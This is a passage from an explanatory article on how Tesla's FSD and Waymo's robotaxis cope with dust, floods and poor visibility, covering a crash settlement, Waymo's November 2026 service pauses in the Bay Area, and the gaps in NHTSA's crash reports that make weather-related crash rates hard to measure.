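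Tesla has settled a lawsuit that Story's daughter brought over the Arizona crash. The terms were not disclosed. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that executives told investors in April that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problem. The settlement does not establish whether FSD was defective, and the article does not explain what Tesla changed about the cameras.

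### Waymo in sandstorms and floods

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so the car or its operator has to choose another response. Waymo said in an October 2025 post that its cars handle sandstorms, but nearly all the detail in the post is about winter. The company describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, closed-course tests in which cars lose traction on ice, and simulations of rare snowfalls. It gives no mileage, visibility or test method for dust.

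Some of the winter technology should be useful in a desert. Waymo's cars slow down when they detect low traction, which loose sand can also cause. They also collect weather data and share it with the other cars in the same city. A wall of dust moving at 30 mph takes ten minutes to travel 5 miles, so data from the first car to reach it could give others time to get off the road. The post does not cover whether Waymo uses the data this way, at what visibility a car would pull over, or whether the company pauses service for dust storms.

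Waymo paused service on 18 November 2026 after heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and several of its cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. One car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets. The pause began at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and had already reduced the number of cars on the road.

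Five days later, the company acted earlier. It stopped service across the Bay Area from 4 am on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. (California had also temporarily barred Waymo from freeways that month, but because of incidents involving a construction zone and police vehicles, not the weather.)

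These pauses show that Waymo keeps its cars off the road in some weather, and that on 18 November it waited too long to do so for some of them. They are not evidence about dust or sensors, since a car can get stuck in a flood that it detects perfectly well. Dust storms leave less time to decide, because the wind from a collapsing thunderstorm can raise a wall of dust within minutes, while forecasters can predict a major winter storm days ahead.

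### What crash reports leave out

Most of NHTSA's nine crashes were reported under its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes that happen while driver assistance or automated driving is on. Outsiders can read these reports, but the most useful part, the description of what happened, is often redacted. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* is a copy of a report on a May 2025 crash in Los Banos, California, in which a Tesla hit a fixed object at 65 mph. The description is redacted as possibly confidential, and the weather is listed as "Unknown".

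Another copy from Platform Aeronaut shows that a report on a Tesla crash in Las Vegas the month before has the same redaction and lists the weather as "Clear". That does not rule out dust, because a truck can raise a thick cloud under a blue sky. Tesla later released the description of a crash in Austin involving its driverless system, in which a dog ran into a junction. If every crash were described in that much detail, researchers could separate glare, fog and dust themselves.

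The effect of clothing is even harder to study because the public summaries list the vehicle, speed, road type and injuries, but not what a pedestrian was wearing. The Uber crash in Tempe is an exception because federal investigators reconstructed it in full. For most crashes, nobody can tell from the report whether a dark coat, a costume or a reflective vest affected detection, so the lack of known cases is not evidence that clothing is harmless.

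The reports are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for this investigation, so it depends heavily on data from Tesla, the company under investigation. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about what it called dangerous gaps in the agency's data on automated vehicles.

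Even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate for dust, because a rate also requires the number of miles driven in dust. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but not by weather. Nine crashes could mean that FSD is dangerous in poor visibility or that millions of cars often drive in those conditions.

The same gap limits what Waymo's record can show. If one in 10,000 of its 200 million miles were driven in a dust storm, that would be 20,000 miles. Even with no crashes in those miles, the true rate could be as high as one crash every 6,700 miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo's overall safety figures are much better than that, but they come almost entirely from clear air.

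NHTSA has asked Tesla for the footage from each crash and a reconstruction of what the driver saw on the screen. The footage would show how thick the dust was and when a person or vehicle became visible. In the Arizona crash, it might also show what Story was wearing.
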